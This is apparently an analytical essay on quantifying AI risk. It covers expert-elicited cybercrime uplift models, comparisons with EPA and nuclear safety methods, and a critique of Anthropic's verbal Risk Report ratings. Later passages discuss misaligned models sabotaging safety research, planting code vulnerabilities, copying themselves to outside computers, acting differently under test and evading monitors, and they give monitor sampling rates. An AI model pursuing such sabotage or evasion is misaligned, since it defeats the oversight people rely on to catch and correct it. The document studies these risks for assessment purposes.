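Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 gangs each make 20 attempts a year, succeed 1% of the time and cause $500,000 of damage per success. They would do $10 million of damage a year. If AI raises the number of gangs to 120, the attempts per gang to 25, the chance of success to 1.5% and the damage per success to $600,000, the total rises to $27 million a year, though no factor rises by more than half. The uplift is the difference of $17 million a year, expressed as money instead of probability.

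An attacker must succeed at every step of an attack, so the chance of success is itself a product of the probabilities for each step. The experts estimate the probability of each step assuming the previous one succeeded. This works if an attacker who fails at one step never reaches the next, because success at the third step then implies success at the first two. The method leaves out partial success, such as when an attacker gets in but leaves traces that make a later step harder.

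Murray and colleagues took the figures for a world without useful AI from police and government reports, security companies and past cases, and had an expert review each model. The data are poor because criminals don't publish their failures, victims often hide attacks to protect their reputations, and values for the same statistic can differ widely between sources. The team measured all harm in dollars for simplicity, although an attack on a hospital or a power company can also kill people.

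### From benchmark scores to probabilities

Murray and colleagues measured AI ability with two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay outsiders to report them. The team ranked the tasks by difficulty and chose five from each benchmark. They could then ask an expert how likely an attack step was to succeed if the attacker had an AI system that could solve a given task and all easier ones.

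They invited 43 cybersecurity experts to do this for one model, which covers ransomware attacks on small companies, and nine accepted. In these attacks, criminals lock a company's data and demand payment. Each expert had to provide 50 estimates in each of two rounds, because there were ten factors and five tasks for each factor. Every estimate consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between them. Between the rounds, experienced forecasters led a discussion of the disagreements.

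The process took weeks or months, and the answers were uneven. One expert's figure for attacks with AI was a third of their figure without it, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every task under one factor, regardless of difficulty. The team also checked whether each expert gave wider ranges when their guesses were far from the group's average, as they should if they take other people's views into account. The correlation was 0.8 for one expert and only 0.08 for another.

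Many critics doubt, with good reason, that benchmark scores are a good guide to real attacks. The benchmark puzzles don't include a security team that could notice the intruder, and neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, which phishing depends on. Scores can also be too low, because testers may not have found the best way to elicit a model's abilities. Murray and colleagues concede that no verifiable data connect a benchmark score to a change in a real attack. The connection therefore depends on the experts' judgement, and the experts disagreed more about the number of attackers and the damage as the tasks became harder.

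Controlled experiments that compare attackers with and without AI would provide better evidence, but they are expensive, nobody can run a realistic one with state intelligence agencies, and they can't measure models that don't exist yet. These are good reasons to ask experts, though they don't make the experts' answers more accurate. The benchmarks at least help the experts imagine the same thing, since "an AI that can solve this task" is more definite than "a more capable AI". A developer that uses a test score as a capability threshold also assumes a connection between tests and harm. Murray and colleagues quantify the connection they assume, so other people can dispute it.

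The baseline may also include a little help from AI. Most of its data cover the previous two or three years, and the team assumed that no AI of that period could solve even the easiest of their chosen tasks. But by May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o could solve 12.5% of the Cybench tasks. If some attackers were already benefiting from AI, the estimated uplift would be too small.

### From estimates to a distribution

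Murray and colleagues turned each expert's answers into distributions. For probabilities they used beta distributions, which are flexible curves that stay between 0 and 1, so a simulation can never draw an impossible value such as 120%. For numbers of attackers and amounts of damage, they used a related curve, the PERT distribution, whose mean is

$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

where $m$ is the most likely value and $a$ and $b$ are the lower and upper ends. If the most likely number of attackers is 100 and the ends are 50 and 600, the mean is 175. The long upper side pulls the mean well above the most likely value. This matters because experts asked for a best guess tend to give the most likely value, and multiplying those guesses together would not give the average damage.

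Each round of the Monte Carlo simulation picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions and multiplies the values. Using one expert per round preserves any relationship between that person's estimates. For example, an expert who expects many more attackers may also expect larger losses, and mixing those estimates with another expert's would hide some of the most extreme results.

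For the ransomware model, the human experts' mean was higher than the middle half of the results, so a few very large values accounted for much of it. A reader who saw only the mean would not know this. For example, if nine results in ten are $1 million and the tenth is $100 million, the mean is almost $11 million, which is not close to any of the results.

In a report on catastrophic risk, the chance of an exceptionally bad year matters most, but even the whole distribution describes only uncertainty about the average damage per year. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that experts find it hard to account for rare, extreme losses when estimating an average. They suggest modelling these losses separately, and note that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a certain amount.

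### Experts simulated by a language model

The nine experts gave estimates for one model. To produce the thousands of estimates for the others, Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic. They gave it descriptions of five imaginary experts with different backgrounds and asked it to answer as each of them. A human expert then checked the answers for implausible ones.

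Using a language model to judge the danger of language models looks circular. The study used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make estimates and also used its Cybench score to set the level for current AI, so the model was estimating how much harm people could do with help from a system about as capable as itself. A language model also helped rank the BountyBench tasks by difficulty.

The procedure isn't strictly circular, because the answers don't affect the test scores. A more serious problem is that one model plays all five characters, so their estimates aren't independent. The characters agreed with one another more than the human experts did, and a second round of estimates didn't improve the results. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that the answer is well known, but it still narrows the final distribution.

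The team could compare the simulated and human experts on the ransomware model. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were as much as 70% lower. If all three were 70% lower, their product would be 37 times lower, which may explain why the two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. The simulated experts also sometimes predicted less harm from an AI that could solve a harder task, even though they were told in the prompt that it could solve all the easier ones too.

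Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. All nine people could be wrong, and a model that matched them perfectly would repeat their mistakes. Murray and colleagues recommend tests on questions with known answers, which would be more informative. Until then, simulated experts may be useful for exploring which factors matter, but a developer that used them for its published figure could understate the risk. It would also have a conflict of interest if it used its own model to simulate the experts.

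### The results of the nine models

In seven of the nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues estimated that attackers with the best AI of October 2025 would cause more damage than attackers without it. This result is less striking because the team had chosen scenarios in which they expected AI to help. The largest relative increase was for phishing by amateurs, because AI can write personalised emails and gather information about their recipients. In their estimates, AI did not consistently help weaker attackers more than stronger ones, and no single factor accounted for most of the uplift across the scenarios. The estimates almost always became higher and more uncertain as AI ability rose.

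The estimated damage fell for espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts had reasoned that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall occurred because their answers often had narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. Suppose the baseline has the PERT distribution described above, with a most likely value of 100 attackers and a mean of 175. A simulated expert who expects slightly more attackers might raise the most likely value to 110 but give a minimum of 60 and a maximum of 200. The mean would then fall by a third, to about 117.

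The team also assumed that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities and that defenders don't improve their own methods. The estimates therefore describe what people could do if a developer's safeguards failed. To estimate the risk with safeguards in place, a developer would have to multiply by the chance that an attacker gets past them, such as the one in five used in the phishing example. Murray and colleagues left this factor out because determined users could still get round the safeguards of leading models.

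The researchers warn against using the exact numbers for decisions, and summing the nine scenarios doesn't give the total risk of cybercrime. The models are more useful for showing where people disagree, for example over whether AI will mainly increase the number of attackers or their chance of success.

### Bayesian networks and risk thresholds

Each of the nine models is a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain quantities joined by arrows, in which the probability of each quantity depends on those with arrows pointing to it. Jackson and colleagues see two main advantages in using these networks for AI: the arrows show which events depend on which, and analysts can update the probabilities when new evidence arrives.

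In the phishing example, suppose that 20% of attackers are skilled. Skilled attackers get round the model's refusals 60% of the time and unskilled ones 10% of the time, for an average of 20%. Of the attackers who get round the refusals, 60% are therefore skilled. Suppose also that skilled attackers get 15% of their emails past the company and unskilled ones 2.5%. Attackers whom the model has helped then get 10% of their emails through, the figure used in the original calculation, compared with 5% for attackers in general.

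Jackson and colleagues compare scenario-based estimates with another leading proposal, which uses a Bayesian network to set risk thresholds. A network suits this purpose because it can give the probability that a risk is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a thousand deaths, and a developer simulates its network 10,000 times, drawing new values for every uncertain input each time. If the risk is above the threshold in 3,000 of the runs, then on the developer's assumptions there is a 30% chance that the AI model exceeds it. If the developer published only the median, the model would appear to be within the threshold, because the risk was below it in most runs.

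The developer can then add new evidence. Suppose that skilled testers fail to extract a working attack tool from the model. Experts think this result was 80% likely if the risk is below the limit and 40% likely if it is above. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of crossing the threshold:

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.4}{0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.7 \times 0.8} \approx 0.18$$

The test reduced the probability that the model exceeds the limit from 30% to about 18%, but the size of the reduction depends on the experts' estimates of 80% and 40%. The developer or regulator also has to decide whether an 18% chance is acceptable. A threshold that sets a risk limit is therefore incomplete until they specify how sure they must be that the model's risk is below it.

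Large networks soon need more probabilities than experts can supply. A yes-or-no event with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024, one for each combination of causes. Murray and colleagues had the same problem with benchmarks. With five tasks in each benchmark, a factor that depends on one benchmark needs 5 estimates, and a factor that depends on three needs 125. They therefore used one benchmark per factor, even where several were relevant. The arrows in a network also can't form a loop, so if attackers and defenders keep responding to each other, the analyst has to add a new copy of the network for every round. A network can only give probabilities for events in its diagram.

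### Biological attacks and loss of control

Cybercrime suits these models because it is common enough to provide data on attackers and losses. Very few people have ever attempted a mass-casualty attack with a biological weapon, so most of the baseline for biological misuse would have to come from judgement. Estimation is hardest where the baseline is zero. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateurs attacking the control systems of a uranium plant. If none has tried before, an expert can't express the effect of AI as a tripling of attempts, because three times zero is zero. The expert has to estimate the number of attempts directly, with no past figure to start from.

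In a risk model for loss of control, the initiating event would be an AI model acting outside its instructions, so the number of criminals would not be an input. The safeguards would include monitoring the AI model and shutting it down. A developer can record how often its models misbehave in tests and in use, so it may have some data on how often the initiating event occurs. The probability that the safeguards fail is harder to estimate, because a capable model might look for weaknesses in them, as a human attacker would, and might behave differently when it detects a test. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the problem to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

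Their method does cover loss of control. One of their examples of a globally catastrophic outcome is a system that improves itself and takes power away from humanity. Assessors can record the pathway, their reasons and a likelihood band, but they have very little evidence for choosing the band. Jackson and colleagues write that most research on catastrophic AI risk, including loss of control, is still mainly qualitative and has few methods for assigning probabilities to its scenarios. Lewis and colleagues' advice to draw the trees even without numbers seems sound for these hazards.

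## The case for cautious point estimates and pass-or-fail tests

An analyst with almost no evidence for a probability can use a method that doesn't require a probability. Health scientists often compare a cautious estimate of exposure with a fixed limit, and engineers check whether a design would survive a severe accident chosen in advance. Regulators have relied on both methods for decades, including for hazards on which they have much more data than anyone has on advanced AI.

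The health calculations are quick, cheap and repeatable. Two analysts who start from the same measurements and standard inputs will get the same answer. By contrast, 11 European teams got widely different answers when they estimated the risk of the same ammonia facility.

Standard inputs also make a result hard to manipulate. Suppose a company pays for a risk assessment of its own waste site. If it can choose a distribution for every input, it can make a dozen small choices that each seem reasonable and all lower the estimated risk, and a reviewer has to find them one by one. If the regulator has fixed most of the inputs, the company has much less to adjust. AI developers are in a similar position, because they assess their own models and want to release them.

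### A limit for a chemical in drinking water

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses fixed limits for chemicals that seem harmless below a certain dose. Suppose researchers feed a chemical to groups of rats, and the highest dose at which they see no harm is 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. People may be more sensitive than rats, so an analyst divides by a safety factor of 10. Some people are more sensitive than others, so the analyst divides by 10 again. The result, 0.1 milligrams per kilogram a day, is called the reference dose. A person should be able to take in that amount every day without an appreciable risk of harm.

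The analyst then estimates how much of the chemical people actually take in. Suppose a town's well water contains 0.7 milligrams per litre. EPA's *Risk Assessment Guidance for Superfund* (2001), which covers the clean-up of hazardous waste sites, gives two litres a day and 70 kilograms as example values for an adult's water consumption and weight. For someone who drinks the water every day, the intake is

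$$\frac{0.7 \times 2}{70} = 0.02 \text{ mg/kg a day}$$

The hazard quotient is the intake divided by the reference dose:

$$\frac{0.02}{0.1} = 0.2$$

A quotient below 1 means the intake is below the limit. A 70-kilogram adult would have to drink ten litres a day to reach a quotient of 1. Small children drink more for their weight, so the analyst should check them separately. A 10-kilogram child who drinks a litre a day has a quotient of 0.7. A survey of how much water the townspeople drink would make the analysis more precise but would be very unlikely to change the decision.

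The reference dose is less reliable than it looks because it depends on what harm the researchers happened to see. If a dose harms 5% of rats, a group of ten rats will show no harm about 60% of the time. A small experiment can therefore produce a higher limit than a large one, even though less evidence should lead to more caution. The safety factors are rough too. Someone who is more sensitive than 98% of the population may be anywhere from 2 to 110 times as sensitive as the median person, depending on the chemical and the effect, so a factor of 10 protects that person from some chemicals but not others.

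EPA usually treats carcinogens differently, assuming that even a tiny dose adds some risk. The analyst multiplies the average daily intake over a lifetime by a slope factor, which represents how strongly the chemical causes cancer. An intake of 0.0001 milligrams per kilogram a day and a slope factor of 0.1 give a lifetime risk of 1 in 100,000. This result is a probability, unlike a hazard quotient, but it is still a point estimate.

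### Reasonable maximum exposure

EPA bases its decisions on the reasonable maximum exposure, which it defines as "the highest exposure that is reasonably expected to occur at a site." A very cautious analyst could instead assume that somebody drinks only water from the most polluted tap in town for 70 years, but the resulting figure might not describe anyone who has ever lived there.

To calculate a cautious estimate of a person's exposure to a chemical, analysts use high values for some inputs, such as how much water people drink and how many years they stay at one address, and average values for others, such as body weight. This limits the excess caution that builds up when every input is set high. For the amount of chemical in the water or soil, they take the average of their samples and raise it in case they sampled too few places. They also calculate a central estimate for a typical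 person. The gap between the two estimates gives a first impression of how much exposure varies.

The weakness of this method is that nobody knows how cautious the result is. EPA notes that a reasonable maximum exposure might correspond to the 90th percentile of the population, the 99.9th, or something else. If 10,000 people use the well, 1,000 of them have a higher exposure than the estimate in the first case, and 10 do in the second.

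### When a quotient is not enough

Readers can't tell from a hazard quotient how many people are over the limit. In an example from EPA's guidance, about half of the US population drinks more than a litre of tap water a day, and 10% drink more than two litres. Suppose one analyst finds 4.2 milligrams of the chemical per litre in a town's water and assumes that people drink two litres a day. Another finds 8.4 milligrams per litre in a different town and assumes one litre. Both get a quotient of 1.2. But if everyone weighs 70 kilograms and water intake varies as in EPA's example, about one adult in six is over the limit in the first town, and about six in ten are in the second.

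Standard inputs would prevent this mistake, because both analysts would have to assume the same amount of water. They don't solve the problem when officials compare different hazards, such as polluted water at one site and polluted soil at another, because the cautious inputs may exaggerate one risk more than the other. EPA's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods and Case Studies* (2014) acknowledges that analysts can't accurately estimate or clearly communicate how cautious such figures are, and that this makes risks harder to compare.

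Readers also can't work out how much harm to expect from a quotient above 1. At a quotient of 1.2, the intake is still about 83 times lower than the dose at which the rats seemed unharmed. Doubling the intake raises the quotient to 2.4 but doesn't necessarily double the chance of illness.

EPA therefore uses distributions for harder cases. With a Monte Carlo simulation that separates variability from lack of knowledge, an analyst can estimate that about 10% of the people exposed are above a given level of risk, and be 95% sure that the true share is no more than 20%. Officials then have to decide openly which percentile of the population to protect. With a single cautious figure, the analyst makes that decision for them by choosing the inputs, and they may not know what it was.

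The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) starts with a point estimate at every site and goes further only if a more complex analysis might change the decision. *Science and Decisions*, a 2009 report by the National Research Council, recommended matching the level of detail to the question because risk assessments were already slow and short of resources. When EPA studied children's exposure to arsenic from treated wood in playgrounds and decks, for example, its analysts first used point estimates to find out which inputs mattered most, then ran a full simulation.

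The simulations also had a large gap, because EPA's 2001 guidance allowed distributions for people's exposure to a chemical but kept a single number for its toxicity to humans. The agency wanted more research before changing that part of the method, and by 2014 it was investigating distributions for reference doses as well. Until an analysis includes distributions for toxicity, it may describe in detail how much water people drink without quantifying a much larger uncertainty about whether the chemical is especially harmful to children. EPA warns that a probabilistic analysis can give a false sense of accuracy when data are sparse. This is a good argument for the simpler method, because readers can more easily see that a point estimate is rough.

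EPA lists a similar danger for point estimates, which people often treat as "the answer". It also thinks point estimates give people less reason to collect better data. A company could use better data to justify a less cautious assumption, but if it sees only a single total, it may not know which measurement would make a difference.

### Design-basis accidents

Reactor licensing also uses fixed limits. Leveson (2003) explains in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* that US regulators evaluate a plant against a set of design-basis accidents, the disturbances it must withstand. For a sudden break in a large pipe, for example, engineers calculate how hot the fuel would get and compare the result with a limit, which US rules set at 2,200°F (about 1,200°C) for the metal tubes around the fuel. If the calculation gives 2,300°F, the design fails, even if the pipe would break only once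 in a million years.

The designers must also assume that something else goes wrong at the same time. Under the single-failure rule, the failure of one active component, such as a pump or a valve, must not disable a whole safety barrier. The reactor in the earlier example breaks this rule because both of its high-pressure emergency pumps draw water through one valve, which could stick shut and stop them both. Engineers can find and fix this weakness without knowing how often valves stick.

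However, adding a second valve would reduce the system's chance of failure only from 0.002 to about 0.0014. Most of the remaining risk comes from the 0.001 chance that a mechanic makes the same mistake on both pumps. An engineer who imagines one component failing at a time would miss this problem, and the design would pass.

The single-failure rule therefore depends on an unstated judgement about likelihood. Engineers can safely ignore double failures only if they are very rare, which requires the failures to be independent. Leveson points out that the assumption of independence no longer holds when software replaces physical devices. Two pumps of different makes are unlikely to break on the same day, but two computers that run the same program and receive the same data will usually make the same mistake. For the same reason, a second copy of an AI model would be a poor check on the first.

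The accident at Three Mile Island involved several failures at once, including closed valves that blocked water from the backup pumps and a relief valve that stuck open. According to a notice in the Federal Register (1995), both major investigations of the accident recommended wider use of probabilistic methods to supplement the traditional ones.

Engineers can also test the wrong situation. Leveson describes an underground silo for the Atlas, an American missile developed in the 1950s. An elevator lifted the fuelled missile to the surface, and the designers had planned its counterweights only for the trip up because they expected the crew to fire the missile. During an exercise, the crew had to lower a fuelled missile. The drive mechanism failed in the last five feet, and the missile fell. The accident widened the silo from 40 feet to about 100.

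Officials may also treat a pass as proof of safety. The baggage door of the DC-10 airliner failed over Windsor, Ontario, and later in a crash near Paris. The head of the US aviation regulator replied "Of course it is safe, we certified it" when an interviewer asked how he could still consider the door safe.

Some engineering rules avoid these problems because they remove a hazard altogether. Several missile launches failed because of mistakes such as electrical plugs connected the wrong way round. A plug that fits only one way prevents that mistake, however tired or careless the technician is. *Beyond Normal Accidents* argues that engineers can prevent whole classes of accidents even though they usually can't predict every scenario in a complex system. This seems to me the best reason for engineers to work without probabilities, because they don't need to estimate the risk from a hazard they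 have removed.

When engineers can't remove a hazard, they can try to limit the damage. In a blog post about probabilistic analysis, Devanney quotes the nuclear engineer Ted Rockwell, who wanted to know that "the consequences of the worst realistic casualty are tolerable." This standard is attractive because it would protect people even if every estimate of likelihood were wrong. But deciding which accidents are realistic also requires a judgement about likelihood.

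### Submarines

In April 1963 the American submarine Thresher sank with 129 people on board. The US Navy responded with SUBSAFE, a programme to keep water out of its submarines and ensure that crews can surface if flooding occurs. The Navy describes the aim as "maximum reasonable assurance", without giving a probability.

To get a submarine certified, its builders must have records showing that they used the right material in each critical part and installed it correctly. Auditors check each vessel before its sea trials. They also check whether people at the shipyards and other facilities follow the rules. The Navy separates the authority to build from the authority to approve, so that a manager who is behind schedule can't simply waive a requirement.

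SUBSAFE doesn't certify submarines on the basis of probabilities because nobody can verify the probabilities. An inspector can look at an X-ray of a weld or trace a bolt to the batch of steel it came from, but no inspection could establish that the chance of fatal flooding is one in a million per dive rather than one in ten thousand.

Nuclear engineers have made claims with the same problem. Devanney quotes Herbert Kouts, who led the Atomic Energy Commission's reactor safety division and told the Associated Press in January 1974 that preliminary results put the odds of a major catastrophe at one in one billion to one in ten billion years for a given reactor. Observers would have to watch 100 reactors for at least ten million years to expect one such accident.

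Before 1963 the Navy lost a submarine every two or three years on average, according to MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, which calls SUBSAFE "wildly successful". Since then the Navy has lost only one at sea, the Scorpion in 1968, which had no SUBSAFE certification. This is strong evidence for the programme as a whole but weaker evidence for leaving out probabilities, because the Navy also introduced strict inspections, better records and independent audits, any of which could explain the improvement.

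SUBSAFE also deals with hulls, pipes and valves, whose behaviour engineers understand well. When designers began to replace mechanical steering with computers, the Navy decided the new technology needed its own certification programme, and issued the requirements in 2004. An AI developer that wanted to copy SUBSAFE would have to write similar requirements, and would need to know which properties of a model an inspector should check.

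### Capability thresholds as pass-or-fail tests

AI developers already use something similar to a pass-or-fail test. When a model crosses a capability threshold, its developer has to add safeguards, whatever the probability of an attack.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, sets two capability levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if, for example, it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and also during development for a Critical one. Anthropic similarly distinguishes help with known chemical and biological weapons (its CB-1 threshold) from help with novel ones that could do even more damage (CB-2).

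Developers can make these tests cautious in ways that resemble the older methods. They can test a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, just as reactor engineers assume that a safety component has failed. They can also treat a model as having crossed a threshold when they can't rule out that it has. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against help with weapons without having established that the model needed them. A threshold works like a hazard quotient of 1, because crossing it leads to action before anyone has demonstrated harm.

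The main advantage is that a developer can set the rule before it sees the result. A company with an expensive new model and a competitor close behind has strong reasons to find a low probability of disaster. It is less able to do so if it has already published the test and the consequences of failing it.

This protection is weaker than EPA's, however. A chemical company can't change the reference dose, but an AI developer writes its own thresholds and can rewrite them. The definitions also contain words such as "meaningful", which two honest assessors could interpret differently. A numerical limit would leave little room for such disagreement. For example, a developer could require that novices who use the model complete fewer than twice as many steps of a laboratory task as novices who use only the internet. It would then have to explain why it chose that limit rather than one and a half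 times as many.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Nobody has measured how harm rises with an AI model's capabilities, as toxicologists can for a chemical by giving rats ten times the dose and counting how many fall ill. A developer may find that its model answers 60% of a set of difficult biology questions, but it has no data on how many more attacks would follow if the model answered 80%. Murray and colleagues had to ask experts how scores on hacking tests relate to damage, and the experts disagreed. Harm may not even rise gradually. If making a weapon takes ten steps, an amateur who gets only nine right still has no weapon, so a model's progress on the first nine might add little danger until it can help with the last.

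Without such a curve, a developer has no sound basis for choosing a safety factor. It could set its threshold at half the score that worries experts, but a model that scores half as high isn't necessarily half as dangerous. A score of 40% might mean that a model can do the easy parts of a project and none of the hard ones, or that it can do every part but makes frequent mistakes. The second model may be more dangerous, because a patient user can try again.

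A chemical also stays the same after its test, but an AI model can become more useful to an attacker after its release, as people connect it to new tools or find better ways to instruct it. A margin that looked wide during the test may therefore disappear even if the developer doesn't change the model.

Choosing a worst case is even harder. Reactor designers could agree on which pipe was the largest, but they worried more about large breaks than about the small ones that the Reactor Safety Study ranked higher. AI has no equivalent of the largest pipe. If assessors assume the most skilled attacker, the deadliest weapon and the failure of every safeguard, almost any capable model will fail, and the test won't help them decide which models need more protection. If they assume a less extreme attacker, they have to decide which attackers are too unlikely to consider, which requires at least a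 rough idea of the probabilities they hoped to avoid estimating.

A pass is also weaker evidence of safety for an AI model than for a steel pipe. Engineers can calculate how much pressure a pipe will bear from its thickness and the strength of the steel. Touzet and colleagues argue that developers can't offer firm guarantees for current models, because they train them instead of designing each part. They call for research into AI systems whose safety developers could verify, particularly to protect against the most severe harms.

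For now, testers have to rely on samples, as toxicologists do with small groups of rats. If a method of getting past a model's refusals works once in 100 attempts on average, there is about a 60% chance that all 50 attempts in a test will fail. The developer could then record a pass, even though a persistent attacker would almost certainly succeed within a few hundred tries.

Pass-or-fail tests are more convincing for the equipment and rules around a model. An inspector can check whether the computers that run it are connected to the internet, much as a SUBSAFE auditor can check a valve. Cutting the connection prevents every attack the model could carry out over it, including those nobody has thought of. But a developer that wants to sell access to the model over the internet has to reconnect the computers, and the inspection covers only the time before that.

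## Verbal ratings and argued conclusions in developers' reports

A capability threshold determines when a developer should add safeguards, but it doesn't measure how much risk remains once they are in place. Anthropic addresses the remaining risk in its Risk Reports, which consist mostly of long arguments that each end in a verbal rating such as "very low".

### What Anthropic's policy requires

Anthropic introduced the reports in February 2026 in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk. Earlier versions had listed specific controls for each level of AI capability. Anthropic explained in version 3.1 (2026) that it had come to think such lists were too rigid. It now recommends that developers make "a strong argument" for safety instead. For example, a developer whose model could help people with basic technical training make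 known biological weapons should argue that small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic admits that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

A later edition of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* requires Anthropic to publish a report every three to six months. The report must cover all of Anthropic's public models and the riskier internal ones, as they stood no more than 30 days before publication. For each threat, Anthropic describes how the harm could happen, what its models can do, and which safeguards it has. It then assesses the remaining risk and explains whether the benefits justify it. It must also disclose noteworthy cases in which its safeguards departed from the previous report's description, even temporarily.

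None of these rules requires a probability. Anthropic (2026) says on its website that the reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but the reports give their ratings in words.

### The ratings in February and August

The first report, Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), covers four threats. The first is sabotage, in which an AI model uses its access to an organisation's systems to make a later catastrophe more likely, for example by altering the results of safety research. The second is automated research so fast that it upsets the balance of power or escapes human control. The third is known kinds of chemical and biological weapons made by individuals or small groups, and the fourth is new kinds that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

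*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is, summarises the ratings in the 186-page August report. They appear below beside the February ratings.

| Threat | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage (in August, "misalignment in high-stakes settings") | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research | Very low | Low |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Higher than in February, but not above low |
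| New chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Anthropic did not define these words or attach probabilities to them in the February summary. Someone who reads "very low" as 1 in 100 and someone who reads it as 1 in a million can both agree with the rating, even though their estimates differ by a factor of 10,000.

The section on sabotage does contain one number. Anthropic gives priority to sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more. It doesn't give the starting likelihood, so the figure shows only the relative size of the increase. Raising the likelihood by half would add 1 in 2,000 if it started at 1 in 1,000, but 1 in 20 if it started at 1 in 10.

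Anthropic also uses the words loosely. Below the February table, it writes that risks are "low" for all four threats, though the table rates three of them "very low". In April it rated the risk of harmful autonomous actions by a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, as very low but higher than for earlier models. In June, in the document accompanying Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it wrote that its assessment of alignment risk "remains" low. In August it presented a move from "very low" to "low" as an increase. "Low" probably sometimes includes "very low" and sometimes means the next step up. The rating for automated research has the same ambiguity. It stayed at "low" in August, according to rud.is, but the February table has "very low".

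Verbal ratings from different developers are even harder to compare. OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" describe what a model can do, while Anthropic's "low" describes the risk left after safeguards. A model could have High capability and pose a low risk, so readers would learn little about which company's models were more dangerous by comparing the labels.

### Absolute and marginal risk

In its February report, Anthropic distinguishes between marginal and absolute risk. Marginal risk is what its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems. Absolute risk is the risk that the whole industry would impose if every developer had similar models and practices.

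Suppose that attackers could use models from five developers equally well, and that there is a 1% chance each year that someone causes a catastrophe with one of them. If one developer withdrew its model, most attackers would switch to another, and the chance might fall only to 0.95%. That developer's marginal risk would be 0.05%, and each of the others could claim the same. The five marginal risks add up to 0.25%, so if every developer published only its own, nobody would be responsible for the remaining 0.75%.

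The policy offers some protection against this. Anthropic has to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if its own contribution is small. If a marginal argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. However, the February summary has only one rating for each threat, so someone who reads only the summary can't tell whether a rating describes absolute or marginal risk.

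### How far the August report formalises misalignment

Misalignment means that an AI model pursues goals or behaves in ways its developers did not intend. In August, Anthropic set out its argument about this threat in a form close to a risk model. The LessWrong forum post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains the argument's structure.

Anthropic starts with the expected catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour in two models, Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. This total covers harm from Anthropic's own models, so the company can't reduce it by pointing to its competitors. Anthropic then divides the total into harm through eight listed pathways, harm through any other pathway, and harm from deliberately engineered misalignment. The listed pathways include doing poor work on safety research, planting weaknesses in computer code for later models to exploit, and copying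 itself to outside computers.

For the listed pathways, Anthropic considers misalignment it has already observed, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and unknown misalignment that appears only in certain situations. The risk from each is in effect a product:

$$\text{risk} = P(\text{misalignment exists}) \times \text{expected harm} \times P(\text{mitigation fails})$$

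This has the structure of a probabilistic analysis, but Anthropic rates the terms in words instead of numbers. For misalignment it has already observed, the first term is "high", while the expected harm and the chance that mitigation fails are both "low". For unknown misalignment that affects everything, the first term is "very low" and the chance that mitigation fails is "somewhat low", but the post doesn't rate the expected harm.

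Readers can't multiply verbal ratings without first assigning them numbers, so two readers can follow the same argument correctly and reach very different estimates. A reader who takes "very low" to mean 0.1% and "somewhat low" to mean 5% gets a 1 in 20,000 chance of severe misalignment that nobody stops. One who takes them to mean 1% and 30% gets about 1 in 330.

The terms also depend on a shared assumption that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately evade the company's oversight. This is Anthropic's most important claim. If it is right, the absence of observed sabotage is good evidence that there hasn't been any, but if it is wrong, misalignment becomes more likely and mitigation less likely to work.

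Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose that without covert capabilities there is a 1% chance of severe misalignment and a 5% chance that mitigation fails, which gives 0.05%. With covert capabilities, the chances are 20% and 80%, which gives 16%. If Anthropic is 95% sure that its models lack these capabilities, the overall figure is

$$0.95 \times 0.0005 + 0.05 \times 0.16 \approx 0.0085$$

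or nearly 1%. That is 17 times the figure for models without covert capabilities, and almost all of it comes from the 5% chance that the assumption is wrong. This is the same kind of dependency as the valve shared by two emergency pumps, except that here the shared part is a belief.

Anthropic also considers the risk from pathways it hasn't listed, much as Kaplan and Garrick added an entry for scenarios nobody had thought of. It rates this risk as low. The LessWrong author finds the argument unsatisfying because, as they understand it, Anthropic did its best to think of pathways and listed the ones it found. I think this criticism is fair, although a number would not have made Anthropic's search more thorough.

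### Numbers inside the verbal argument

The August report does give some numbers for the safeguards. Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably make several harmful attempts, that many would occur where its models are monitored, and that the company would notice at least one and respond. According to rud.is, one of the monitors examines 25% of the more consequential actions of common coding agents (AI systems that write and run software) and 0.2% of other internal traffic in which models use tools.

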